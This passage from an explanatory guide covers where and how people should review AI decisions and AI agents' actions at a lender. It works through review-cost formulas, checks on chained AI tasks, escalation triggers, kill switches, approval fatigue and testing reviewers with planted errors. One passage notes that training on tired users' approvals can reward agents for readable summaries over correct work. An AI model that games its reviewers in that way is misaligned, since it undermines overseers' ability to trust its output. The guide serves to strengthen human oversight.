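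The peak review load can be far above the average. In Deng's card-payment data, a cautious policy sent 46% of payments to people on average, but in at least one hour in twenty it sent all of them. A manager who hired only enough analysts for the average would be short of staff when the system had the least evidence to act alone.

### Spending checks to learn the error rate

All these calculations depend on p, which the lender has only estimated. If the AI's true error rate in the medium-risk group were 3% instead of 6%, each review would lose the lender $3.70, and reviewing the group would cost $5,550 a year instead of saving $26,400. It can therefore be worth having people check some files just to learn how often the AI is wrong.

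Such a check improves a decision about every later file in the group, even if the checked file was fine, whereas a review corrects one file. Ye and colleagues' method, which includes the square-root rule from the discussion of three-way tests, divides a limited number of these checks among tasks. It estimates an average for each task and does not look for individual files to correct.

Ye and colleagues start with three checks on each task. After each further check, their algorithm updates its estimate of that task's difficulty and calculates which task to check next to reduce the overall error most per dollar. For a task already checked n times, the error reduction per dollar from one more check is proportional to importance × difficulty ÷ (cost × n²).

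Suppose judging irregular income has a difficulty of 4 and reading ordinary pay slips has a difficulty of 1, with equal importance and cost. After ten checks on each, another check is worth 4 ÷ 100 = 0.04 on irregular income and 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01 on pay slips, so the next check goes to irregular income. Once irregular income has had 20 checks and pay slips still have 10, both values are 0.01. From then on, irregular income gets about two checks for every one on pay slips, in line with the square-root rule.

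A task can look easy by luck after only three checks. The algorithm therefore adds a margin to each difficulty estimate so that it doesn't stop checking a task too early. The margin is large when a task has had few checks and shrinks as checks accumulate.

In a simulation with 100 tasks that varied widely in difficulty, the method's error after 2,000 checks was about a quarter lower than with an even split. On the 68-question survey, the method was slightly better than the even split above about 1,650 checks, but worse below that. The margin was not always enough, because on some yes-or-no questions the first few people happened to agree, so the algorithm treated those questions as easy and sent checks elsewhere while its estimates were still poor.

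A lender's AI errors are also yes-or-no and mostly rare, so the lender could easily run into the same problem. If a group of files has a 6% error rate, a sample of ten will contain no errors more than half the time. This is another reason for a small lender to start with an even split and only later concentrate on the difficult tasks.

Random checks also take time from the people who do the reviews. Deng calculated a fraud team's total human workload if it automated approvals only where random checks had shown the risk to be low enough. On one set of online payments, with results arriving three days late, checking 5% of payments meant people had to look at 27.0% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Checking 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, but checking 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the checks themselves took up most of the time. The best rate was different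 for other data, but very low and very high rates both wasted people's time.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that an AI score can direct human attention comes from medicine. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

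In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
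| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures in the first row come from earlier results of the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The panel also reports that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, as readings per examination fell from two to roughly 1.1.

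The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings, because they include cancers that the readers missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could. The trial therefore shows that the rule saved a lot of work and was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish that the rule prevented interval cancers.

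The rule worked partly because the score was informative. In a separate study, the version of the software used in the trial gave its top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45% of the interval cancers. If nobody had read the examinations with scores below 10, screening would have missed about one in eight of the cancers it found in that study.

A radiologist read every examination in the trial, and the score determined only whether a second person also looked. Results like these therefore don't support letting AI approve low-risk cases alone, though lenders sometimes cite them for that purpose. The closest parallel in finance is a bank where two officers approve every loan and management is considering whether the second is necessary.

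The formula also applies to a second review if p becomes the chance that the file is still wrong after the first officer. In the 10,000-decision example, with L at $1,000 again, the first officer misses 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct files. This leaves about 8.5% of the high-risk files and 2.7% of the medium-risk files wrong. If a second officer is just as accurate and makes her mistakes independently, her review gains about $36 on a high-risk file and loses about $5 on a medium-risk one. The lender should therefore have two officers review each high-risk file, one review each medium-risk file, and none review the rest.

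Some features of screening make this easier than it is in lending. A missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, whoever read the mammogram, but a lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Tumours also don't adapt to the software, while a fraudster who learns that nobody reviews loans below $2,000 will apply for $1,900, and the "low-risk" group will stop being low-risk. A lender that copies the Swedish rule should therefore also send a random sample of low-risk files to an officer.

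The trial also can't separate the effects of the two things the AI did. The better detection may have come from the software marking suspicious areas, while the saving in work came from fewer second readings. A lender whose AI only ranks files can be more confident of saving work than of better detection.

### Rare disasters

Suppose one kind of AI error costs $5 million, and officers would catch it 70% of the time. If the error happens once in 100,000 decisions, reviewing a file prevents an average of $35 in losses, more than the $25 that the officer's time and wrong overrides cost. If it happens once in 200,000, a review prevents only $17.50. The lender with 10,000 decisions a year can't tell these two rates apart, because it will most likely see no such error for several years at either rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 decisions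 without such an error.

The formula also treats one loss of $5 million as equivalent to 5,000 losses of $1,000. A large bank might accept that, but the single large loss could bankrupt a small lender that could survive the smaller ones. The small lender would do better to prevent the large loss altogether, for instance by having the payment system reject any loan above a fixed sum, than to rely on an officer to notice it once in ten years.

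### Errors that many files share

Finding an error in one file often helps reveal errors in others, but the total for 10,000 files leaves this out because it only adds up the gains from each file. If an employer changes the layout of its pay slips and the AI misreads 200 of them, an officer who notices one can have the other 199 corrected. Her review is then worth up to $200,000, although the formula gives it the value of a single correction.

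This is a strong reason to review some low-risk files even though each review loses $17.90 on average. Reviewing 200 of them at random would cost the lender about $3,600 a year. If a new fault raised the error rate among the 8,000 low-risk files from 1% to 6%, it would cost $400,000 a year, and the officer reviewing the sample would find about eight errors instead of one or two. The same reasoning does not justify reviewing all 8,000, because once the officer has seen the same mistake several times, she learns little from further examples.

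Officers' misses can also have a shared cause. A 70% catch rate may mean an officer catches any given error seven times out of ten, or that she always catches seven kinds of error and never the other three. If she believes an annual bonus counts as regular income, she will pass every file with that mistake, and a second officer with the same training may pass them too. The earlier figure of $36 for a second review holds only if the officers' misses have no shared cause.

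### Duties that have no price

A lender or insurer cannot use the formula to drop a review that the law requires. If Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial of care, an insurer has to pay for those reviews even if every one loses money by this calculation. The insurer can still use the formula for tasks around the review, such as deciding whether software should gather the patient's records first.

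If the lender believes it has a moral rather than legal duty to give rejected applicants a decision by a person, it is more honest to decide first which applicants will get one, count the officers' time as a cost of that decision, and apply the formula to the remaining files. The lender could instead add, say, $500 to L for every refusal, but nobody can measure that amount. A manager who wants to keep the review can raise it until the formula favors review, and one who wants to cut costs can lower it. L also counts only when the AI is wrong, and an applicant may be owed a hearing even when the AI is right.

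## Place reviews in a chain of tasks and among the actions of AI agents

A lender can calculate the gain from each review correctly and still put its reviewers in the wrong places, because most tasks in a workflow use the results of earlier ones. Suppose the AI system reads $4,200 a month on a pay slip that shows $3,200. The affordability calculation then starts from the wrong income, the estimated chance of default comes out too low, and the system recommends too large a loan. The officer who reviews the recommendation sees three results that agree with one another, so the mistake is harder to notice than it would have been right after the system read the pay slip. Fixing it also takes more work at this stage, because three later tasks have to be repeated, whereas a clerk who caught it immediately would only have had to change one number.

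Handovers take time too. Suppose an officer who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes comparing documents, which costs $10. A clerk on $30 an hour could do it for $5. But if the officer needs four minutes to explain the file and the clerk needs four minutes to take it in, the handover costs $6, and the lender loses a dollar by using the clerk. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that this cost depends on where the work changes hands. It is low when there is a finished result to pass on, such as a verified income figure, and high in the middle of a conversation about illness and missed payments, because the next person has to reconstruct what the first one knew.

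### A faster task moves the queue

Speeding up one task may only lengthen the wait for the next. Suppose clerks prepare 32 applications a day and an officer decides 32, at 15 minutes each. An AI system takes over the preparation and finishes 96 a day. If enough applications arrive to keep it busy, the officer's queue grows by 64 files a day, and after five days she has ten days' work waiting. Her manager can hire more officers or send her fewer files. If the manager does neither, she may start spending less time on each file without anyone having decided that she should.

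In software development, the amount of work to review has already grown faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed with AI, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

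| What happened to a code change | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The company's chosen measure, completed changes, reflected the speed-up but none of this. Changes the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than the same developer's other changes of similar size in the same month.

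He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost review had been catching few problems, or perhaps the damage takes longer to show, as with code that nobody understands well enough to modify. The data can't show which explanation is right. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

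*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same pressure at other organisations. It also describes a debate in which some developers see human review as the obstacle to the gains AI promised, while others want people accountable at every step. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A firm can instead keep human review but do it at fewer, better-chosen points. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly.

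### One check for several AI tasks

Demirer and colleagues worked out when several AI tasks should share one human check. In their model, either a person does a task alone, AI does it and a person checks the result, or AI does it and passes the result unchecked to another AI task. They call a run of adjacent AI tasks with a single check at the end a *chain*.

Suppose one check takes *t* minutes, the AI succeeds with probability *q*, and it tries again after every failure. It needs 1 ÷ *q* attempts on average, so a person spends *t* ÷ *q* minutes checking. A chain succeeds only if every task in it does, so its expected checking time is

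*t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *t* is the time to check the last task only. Adding a task lowers the chance of success but doesn't add a check.

The consequences can be surprising, as one of their examples shows. The times are in minutes here for convenience.

| Task | Person alone | One check of the AI's work | AI success rate | Expected checking time if AI does only this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
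| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A manager who considered the tasks one at a time would give the first two to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Chaining all three takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. Because chaining is faster, the AI is given a task at which it fails seven times in ten. The chain needs almost four attempts on average, but each requires only a four-minute check, and nobody has to spend 25 minutes on the first task.

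The order of the work matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two tasks that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the quickest plan is for people to do everything, which takes 28 minutes. If the two tasks that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI can chain them, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A lender could have AI read the documents and calculate affordability before a clerk telephones the applicant, so that the call doesn't interrupt the chain. The model also implies that a better AI system may save little until it is reliable enough for the lender to remove a check, and then save a lot at once.

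These results depend on four assumptions:

- The final check reveals any failure, wherever in the chain it happened.
- Checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last task. Demirer and colleagues note that a small extra charge for each added task would not change the logic.
- Failures are independent of one another.
- The AI can try again as often as necessary, at no cost except another check.

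The third assumption is weak in lending. If a photograph of a pay slip is blurred, the AI may fail at several tasks on that file, which makes a chain more reliable across all files than the formula implies. But the AI will probably fail on the second attempt too, so retrying helps less than the formula implies.

Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with records of what people use Claude for, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. Runs of adjacent AI tasks were very short, averaging 1.45 tasks, but longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings. In a second dataset, in which practitioners had recorded the order of business processes, the average was 1.16, again above chance. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be an AI task if its immediate neighbour was one, and 4 to 6 points more likely after they allowed for differences between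 kinds of occupation or task. In the practitioners' data, processes whose AI-suited tasks were more scattered used AI for less of the work, but the researchers could not detect that effect in the occupational data.

These findings are all associations. Adjacent tasks may both use AI because they involve the same documents. The records also don't show where anyone checked the results, so they are stronger evidence that AI tasks cluster together than that firms save by checking only at the end.

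### Five checks or one

Suppose AI does five tasks in a row, each right 98% of the time. A check after any one task costs $10, and redoing a faulty task costs $12. An officer can instead make one check at the end for $15, but if she finds a fault, the AI and staff have to redo the whole case, which costs $60. Assume for now that every check is perfect and every redo works.

| | A check after each task | One check at the end |
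|---|---|---|
| Checks | 5 × $10 = $50 | $15 |
| Chance of a redo | 2% for each task | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% for the case |
| Expected cost of redoing work | 5 × 2% × $12 = $1.20 | 9.6% × $60 = $5.76 |
| Total per case | about $51 | about $21 |

The single final check is much cheaper, although it finds a fault in almost one case in ten. If a redo can fail as often as the original work, the total costs hardly change when each task is right 98% of the time, but both are about $57 per case at 90%. At 80%, the final check costs $138 per case and the five separate checks cost $65.

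Real reviewers miss errors, and a mistake made early may be hard to see at the end. Suppose the officer catches 70% of errors when she checks each task, but only 50% when she checks the finished case. The five checks then leave about 3.0% of cases wrong, and the final check leaves 4.8%. The final check saves about $33 a case, so it is still the better choice unless an uncorrected error costs more than roughly $1,800.

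Now suppose the second task sends a payment that the lender can't get back, and a mistake in either of the first two tasks makes that payment wrong. About 4% of payments are then wrong. The final check finds them all, but only after the money has gone. At $5,000 for each wrong payment, the lender loses an average of $198 a case, far more than the $30 it saved on checks. Trying again makes the loss worse, because each new attempt sends another payment.

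Instead of returning to five checks, the lender can have the AI prepare the payment, have an officer check the first two tasks together, and let the payment system send only what she approved. If this check costs $10 and the final check still costs $15, the total with redone work is about $28 a case. The lender pays $7 more than with only a final check and avoids the $198 loss. In a longer workflow, it would put a check before each action it can't undo and review the reversible tasks between those actions together.

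### When an agent must stop and ask

An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a lender often cannot decide in advance where a person should check its work. The lender can instead set *escalation triggers* of the kind the Financial Stability Board recommends, conditions that require the agent to stop and pass the case to a person. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) advises banks to determine how much they will delegate, what an error would do and who can intervene, as well as what the agent can do.

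Five kinds of condition for human review cover most of what a payments agent might get wrong. The first is a large amount, and the limit should apply to totals as well as single payments, because a hundred wrong payments of $900 cost more than one of $10,000. Irreversible actions need a lower limit than reversible ones. Novel cases need review because the agent's good record comes from familiar ones. Payments also need review when they affect people who would suffer more than others from a mistake or have a stronger claim to a human decision. The last condition is a conflict between two sources, since at least one must be wrong and software can detect the conflict without identifying which.

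The set below is for an invented agent that pays out approved loans and refunds.

| Trigger | The agent stops if | Who decides, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | One payment exceeds $10,000, or payments to one person exceed $15,000 in a day | A payments officer compares the sum with the signed contract |
| Irreversibility | The payment exceeds $1,000 and the bank could not recall it | A payments officer confirms the recipient and the account |
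| Novelty | The account does not appear in the borrower's bank statements | A clerk rings the borrower on the number in the original application |
| Affected person | The borrower has reported fraud, is in a hardship arrangement or has died | The officer who handles that borrower's case decides |
| Conflict | The name, sum or account differs between the contract and the payment instruction | A clerk finds out which is right and corrects the other |

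The lender should test the set of triggers on last month's payments before using it. Suppose it would have stopped 50 of 600 payments a day and each review takes six minutes. One officer could handle those five hours of work. If the novelty trigger instead covered every account the lender had never paid before, it would stop nearly every new borrower's loan. At 200 stops a day, reviews would take 20 hours of staff time, and the officers would soon learn that most stopped payments have nothing wrong with them.

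Ordinary software outside the agent should test these conditions and hold the payment, because an agent that has misunderstood a case may also misjudge whether the case is unusual. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes keeping the triggers in one component that all of a firm's agents use, so that a manager can change a limit once instead of separately for each agent. The design specifies when to involve a person, which person to involve, whether she approves, corrects or only monitors, and how the request reaches her. The request includes the proposed action and its context, so she doesn't have to reconstruct the case.

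The lender also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For payments, the safe default is to hold the money and pass the request to a deputy after, say, an hour. A different default may be right if the delay itself would cause harm, as when a borrower needs a refund to pay rent that day.

Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the firm may be able to automate them. This is reasonable if the approvals were careful. But if the officer had stopped reading, the lender would rely on the same record to remove a check from payments that nobody had examined.

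### What large firms say they prohibit

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG reported in September 2026 that 49% of the organisations in its US survey had defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not make decisions autonomously, and 62% were building, testing or deploying agents. An earlier KPMG survey found that 43% had ruled out autonomous action in certain high-risk uses, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That survey covered a different group of businesses, so the difference between the two figures isn't evidence of a rise. Neither figure measures how many organisations enforce the prohibition through software rather than only stating it in a policy document.

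Fewer firms seem to have fixed rules for the cases in between. KPMG's second-quarter *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) asked 204 leaders at US organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue what leads to an AI output being overridden. The most common answers were conflict with legal requirements (47%) and low confidence or quality scores (43%). Only 29% named predefined risk thresholds, and 33% said overrides happen case by case without formal criteria.

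The most common plan for reducing the risks of agents, at 52%, was to have a person validate their outputs without overseeing each action. In the first quarter, KPMG (2026) had found that 63% required human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. Validating outputs is essentially one check at the end of a chain. It suits an agent that drafts a report, but not one that pays somebody before a person sees the output.

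### Before, during or after

The right time for a person to check an agent's action depends on whether the lender can undo the action and how many wrong actions the agent could take before somebody intervenes.

| Timing | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Infrequent actions that the lender can't undo | Work waits for the person, who may stop reading if requests are frequent |
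| Monitoring with power to stop | Actions that take time, or that the lender can hold for a while | It fails if the person notices too late |
| Review afterwards | Numerous actions that the lender can undo cheaply | Errors accumulate until the review |

Suppose the payments agent makes 75 payments an hour over an eight-hour day, and a fault makes one in ten of them wrong. A review at the end of a five-day week would find 300 wrong payments. An officer who watches the agent and stops it after 20 minutes would limit the damage to two or three wrong payments. If the bank also holds every payment for 30 minutes before releasing it, she can cancel those before the money leaves. Borrowers wait half an hour longer, but monitoring with a hold provides much of the protection of prior approval without 600 approvals a day.

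Monitoring of this kind requires a way to stop the system, and many banks don't have one. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer that found most banks unprepared to stop or report an AI model that goes wrong. Dashboards are more common, at least among the firms that KPMG surveyed, where 70% used them to follow AI performance in real time, but a dashboard alone doesn't let a person stop the system. The switch also has to leave the work in a known state. If an officer stops the agent halfway through a batch of refunds, she needs a list of the refunds already sent, or she may pay some borrowers twice when she restarts it.

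Reviewing payments afterwards is still useful when an agent is under closer control, because it can reveal patterns that no single payment shows. For example, forty refunds may each look reasonable, but a reviewer who sees them together can notice that they all went to customers of one branch.

### Does approving an agent's actions wear people out?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents for long periods weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent's user has her own work to finish and must also judge each action the agent proposes. She faces long plans and records that appear faster than she can read them. After many approvals she stops paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. She also does less of the underlying work herself and loses the skill she would need to notice a mistake. The psychologist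 Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs her.

They also warn that developers may count a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, retraining on their approvals rewards readable summaries over correct work.

Some of their proposals reduce the number of decisions. A firm can set limits within which the agent acts freely, and require explicit verification only before consequential actions. Software can check whatever needs no judgement. The agent can also finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch. An officer who sees 40 refunds side by side might notice that two borrowers share a bank account, which she would probably miss if she approved the refunds one at a time. But batching does not guarantee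 careful review, as Cigna's doctors showed when they signed 50 denials at once.

Other proposals protect the human reviewer. Firms would enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also test reviewers with planted errors and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. A lender could apply the last rule by not letting staff with sales targets review the payments agent's requests.

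This position paper draws on other people's research and does not test its proposals together. Some of its evidence is indirect, such as early findings on brain activity in people who write essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is stronger than the second. People do learn to supervise new machines, but an officer learns little from her approvals if nobody tells her which were wrong.

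Contrary to another objection, better explanations and logs would not be enough. They help, but people rarely read explanations closely, and a wrong explanation can anchor a reviewer's judgement. A better screen also can't help an officer who has been approving requests for six hours without a break.

They also suggest tracking reviewers' behaviour, for example whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a firm could use the records in performance appraisals. An officer who knows that her manager times her reviews may simply leave each request open longer.

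## Design and test a review that can change the outcome

A loan officer can leave a file open for ten minutes and then approve it without having looked at the pay slip. Her review is useful only if it changes the decision on some files, whether the law requires it or the lender added it based on its own analysis. How often it changes a decision depends largely on her screen, caseload and instructions, all of which the lender controls.

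### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence beyond the AI's answer, the skill to judge it, enough time, authority to refuse, and no penalty for delay. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar list by the philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer can change the outcome, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance) and intends to do the job properly.

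| Condition | Choice for the loan officer | Common substitute that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The screen opens on the pay slips and bank statement | A summary written by the AI |
| Skill | She has decided such loans without AI, and has practised on the AI's real past errors | A course on how the AI works |
| Time | A daily limit on files, based on timed careful reviews | A target for files per hour |
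| Authority | She can approve, refuse or change the sum herself, with equal effort | Only her manager can overrule the AI |
| No penalty for delay | A "waiting for information" button stops the clock on the file | A bonus for fast decisions that counts waiting files against her |

Reviewers need skill at the task itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these percentages are rough because the beginner and advanced groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a lender shouldn't choose reviewers because they are keen users of AI.

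To set the daily limit, the lender can ask a few officers to review 40 files as carefully as they would want their own applications reviewed. Suppose 30 files take six minutes each and ten take 15 minutes. The average is 8.25 minutes, so five hours of reviewing allows for 36 files. A manager who used the typical time of six minutes would set the limit at 50, and the officer would have to rush the difficult files to reach it.

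A reviewer's authority depends on what happens after they reject an AI system's output. In 2019 the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, wrote that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for overriding an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the ICO asks for a manageable caseload and a log of overrides with reasons. A lender should also ask officers to write a sentence explaining why they agree with the system, so that agreeing isn't the easier option.

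### Which methods help reviewers catch errors

*Judging first* means the officer records her own answer before she sees the AI's. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that this reduces anchoring, but people often give up a correct answer once the AI disagrees. In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then again after seeing an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases.

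Pathology experts did something similar in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They made their own estimates and then moved them towards the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. A lender should therefore save the officer's first answer and, when it differs greatly from the AI's, send the case to someone else instead of just letting the officer revise her answer.

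Asking the loan officer a smaller question, without showing her the AI's answer, may work better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People who answered parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show this difference. The loan officer could mark which payments on a pay slip recur every month, and software could compare the total with the AI's figure. This takes less time than a full second reading and checks for the mistake with the annual bonus.

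Explanations help in some tasks but not others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people worked on visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation as well left their accuracy about the same but made them more confident. Explanations helped a great deal when 80 other people worked on verbal logic questions, 60% of which the AI answered correctly.

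| Shown to participants | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

One plausible reason is that readers can check an argument about a text against the text itself, but can't as easily check a verbal description of a visual pattern. Explanations of predictions may be even harder to check. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), written analyses by an AI model did not significantly change people's accuracy when they predicted incomes or reoffending. In lending, "I counted the $500 on line four as regular pay" is a useful explanation because the loan officer can look at line four. A paragraph on why the applicant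 seems reliable gives her nothing to check and might only make her more confident.

*Uncertainty displays* show how sure the AI is. In the diabetes experiment, accuracy improved significantly among people who saw the AI's confidence alongside their own. Cohen and colleagues found that probabilities gave no benefit in the logic questions and a small advantage in the puzzles, which could be due to chance. If the lender's score does predict errors, "the AI was wrong in 26 of the last 100 files like this" is probably easier to use than "74% confident".

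*Prompts that force reflection* make the reviewer stop and think, for example by asking her to name a reason the AI might be wrong. The evidence for them is mixed. AI-written questions of this kind did not significantly improve accuracy in the diabetes experiment, but it had only 18 people in each group and could have missed a modest benefit. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an earlier diabetes study in which guided reflection combined with explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. Reviewers will probably start answering without thinking if every file has a prompt, so the lender could use prompts only for files where two documents conflict.

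*A second independent reviewer* has a strong argument behind it but less direct evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends spreading oversight over several people, but it offers a framework and does not test it. A lender can run its own test by giving two officers the same 50 files, each with one known error. If each officer catches 30 errors and their misses are unrelated, both should catch about 18 of the same errors, and together they should catch about 42. If both catch the same 28, together they catch only 32, so the second salary pays for only two more caught errors. The second officer must not see the first one's decision, or she may anchor on it.

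*Rotation* is common practice at airports. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, quotes an EU rule that people screening cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes, then do something else for at least ten. The exact limit has little research behind it, and *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. A loan officer might finish only two files in 20 minutes, so a lender should not copy that limit, but it can test whether officers catch fewer errors late in a session.

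Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers doing artificial checking tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises. A lender should therefore try one change at a time on its own files, starting with the cheapest. Setting the review screen to open on the documents costs almost nothing, while adding a second reviewer doubles the wage bill.

### What reviewing is like for the people who do it

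The 2025 workshops run by Faas and colleagues involved 12 people who had experience marking student work in computer science or psychology. In four groups of three, the participants checked an AI system's marks on 82 answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. All four groups concluded that they didn't have time for this, and many participants felt frustrated or useless.

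They then looked for better ways to use the time, such as checking answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and the work of students who had narrowly failed. One participant who looked for marks the AI had wrongly withheld enjoyed the work more than the others did. A loan officer might also find it more worthwhile to look for applicants the AI has wrongly refused than to confirm a queue of approvals.

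The groups then drew their ideal screens on paper, with filters, confidence scores, break reminders, and progress bars for small goals. Two groups deliberately left out an "accept" button for each answer because it would tempt them to mark everything again. That design would suit selective review, but a lender can't use it where the law requires a decision on every file. One group drew a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI can make the work more sociable but may also increase bias.

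In the 2026 study, Faas and colleagues spent three months following eight university tutors at work as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and collected four questionnaires from the tutors. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes.

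| Change | What happened | Possible version for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous | Officers choose the order of their files, but not which ones to skip |
| Page for sharing cases with other tutors | It created a sense of community | A weekly discussion of difficult files |
| Comments on tutors' own feedback | Tutors valued them but wanted them sooner and more often | The right answer appears soon after each test file |
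| Saving a conversation for later | Tutors discussed it little, though some used it to consult colleagues | The "waiting for information" button |
| Messages to students | Tutors used them mainly to correct specific problems | The officer contacts the applicant directly |
| One update to the AI based on tutors' feedback | Tutors saw that they could have an effect, but wanted this continuously | A monthly list of faults that officers found and the vendor fixed |

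The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about what counted as a good answer. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and "the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen cannot solve this, because somebody has to decide what the AI system ought to do. At a lender, for example, the head of lending has to decide how many months an employee must work overtime before it counts as regular income. Until she does, two careful officers can treat the same pay slip differently, and nobody can say which one is wrong.

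Both studies are small, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. Neither study counted how many AI errors people caught, so they are better evidence of what makes reviewing bearable than of what makes it accurate. The two are probably connected, since a bored officer who doesn't know whether her work matters has little reason to keep looking for errors.

### Measure reviewers with planted errors

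A lender can't learn its catch rate from ordinary files, because it doesn't know about the errors that everyone missed. Instead, it can plant known errors by taking old applications with verified answers, changing the names and dates, and adding a specific error to the AI's output. If the altered file shows a bonus as regular income, the lender has to recalculate affordability and the recommendation too, or the mismatch will reveal the test. Software must keep every planted file away from payments and real applicants. Officers should know that test files exist, but not which ones they are.

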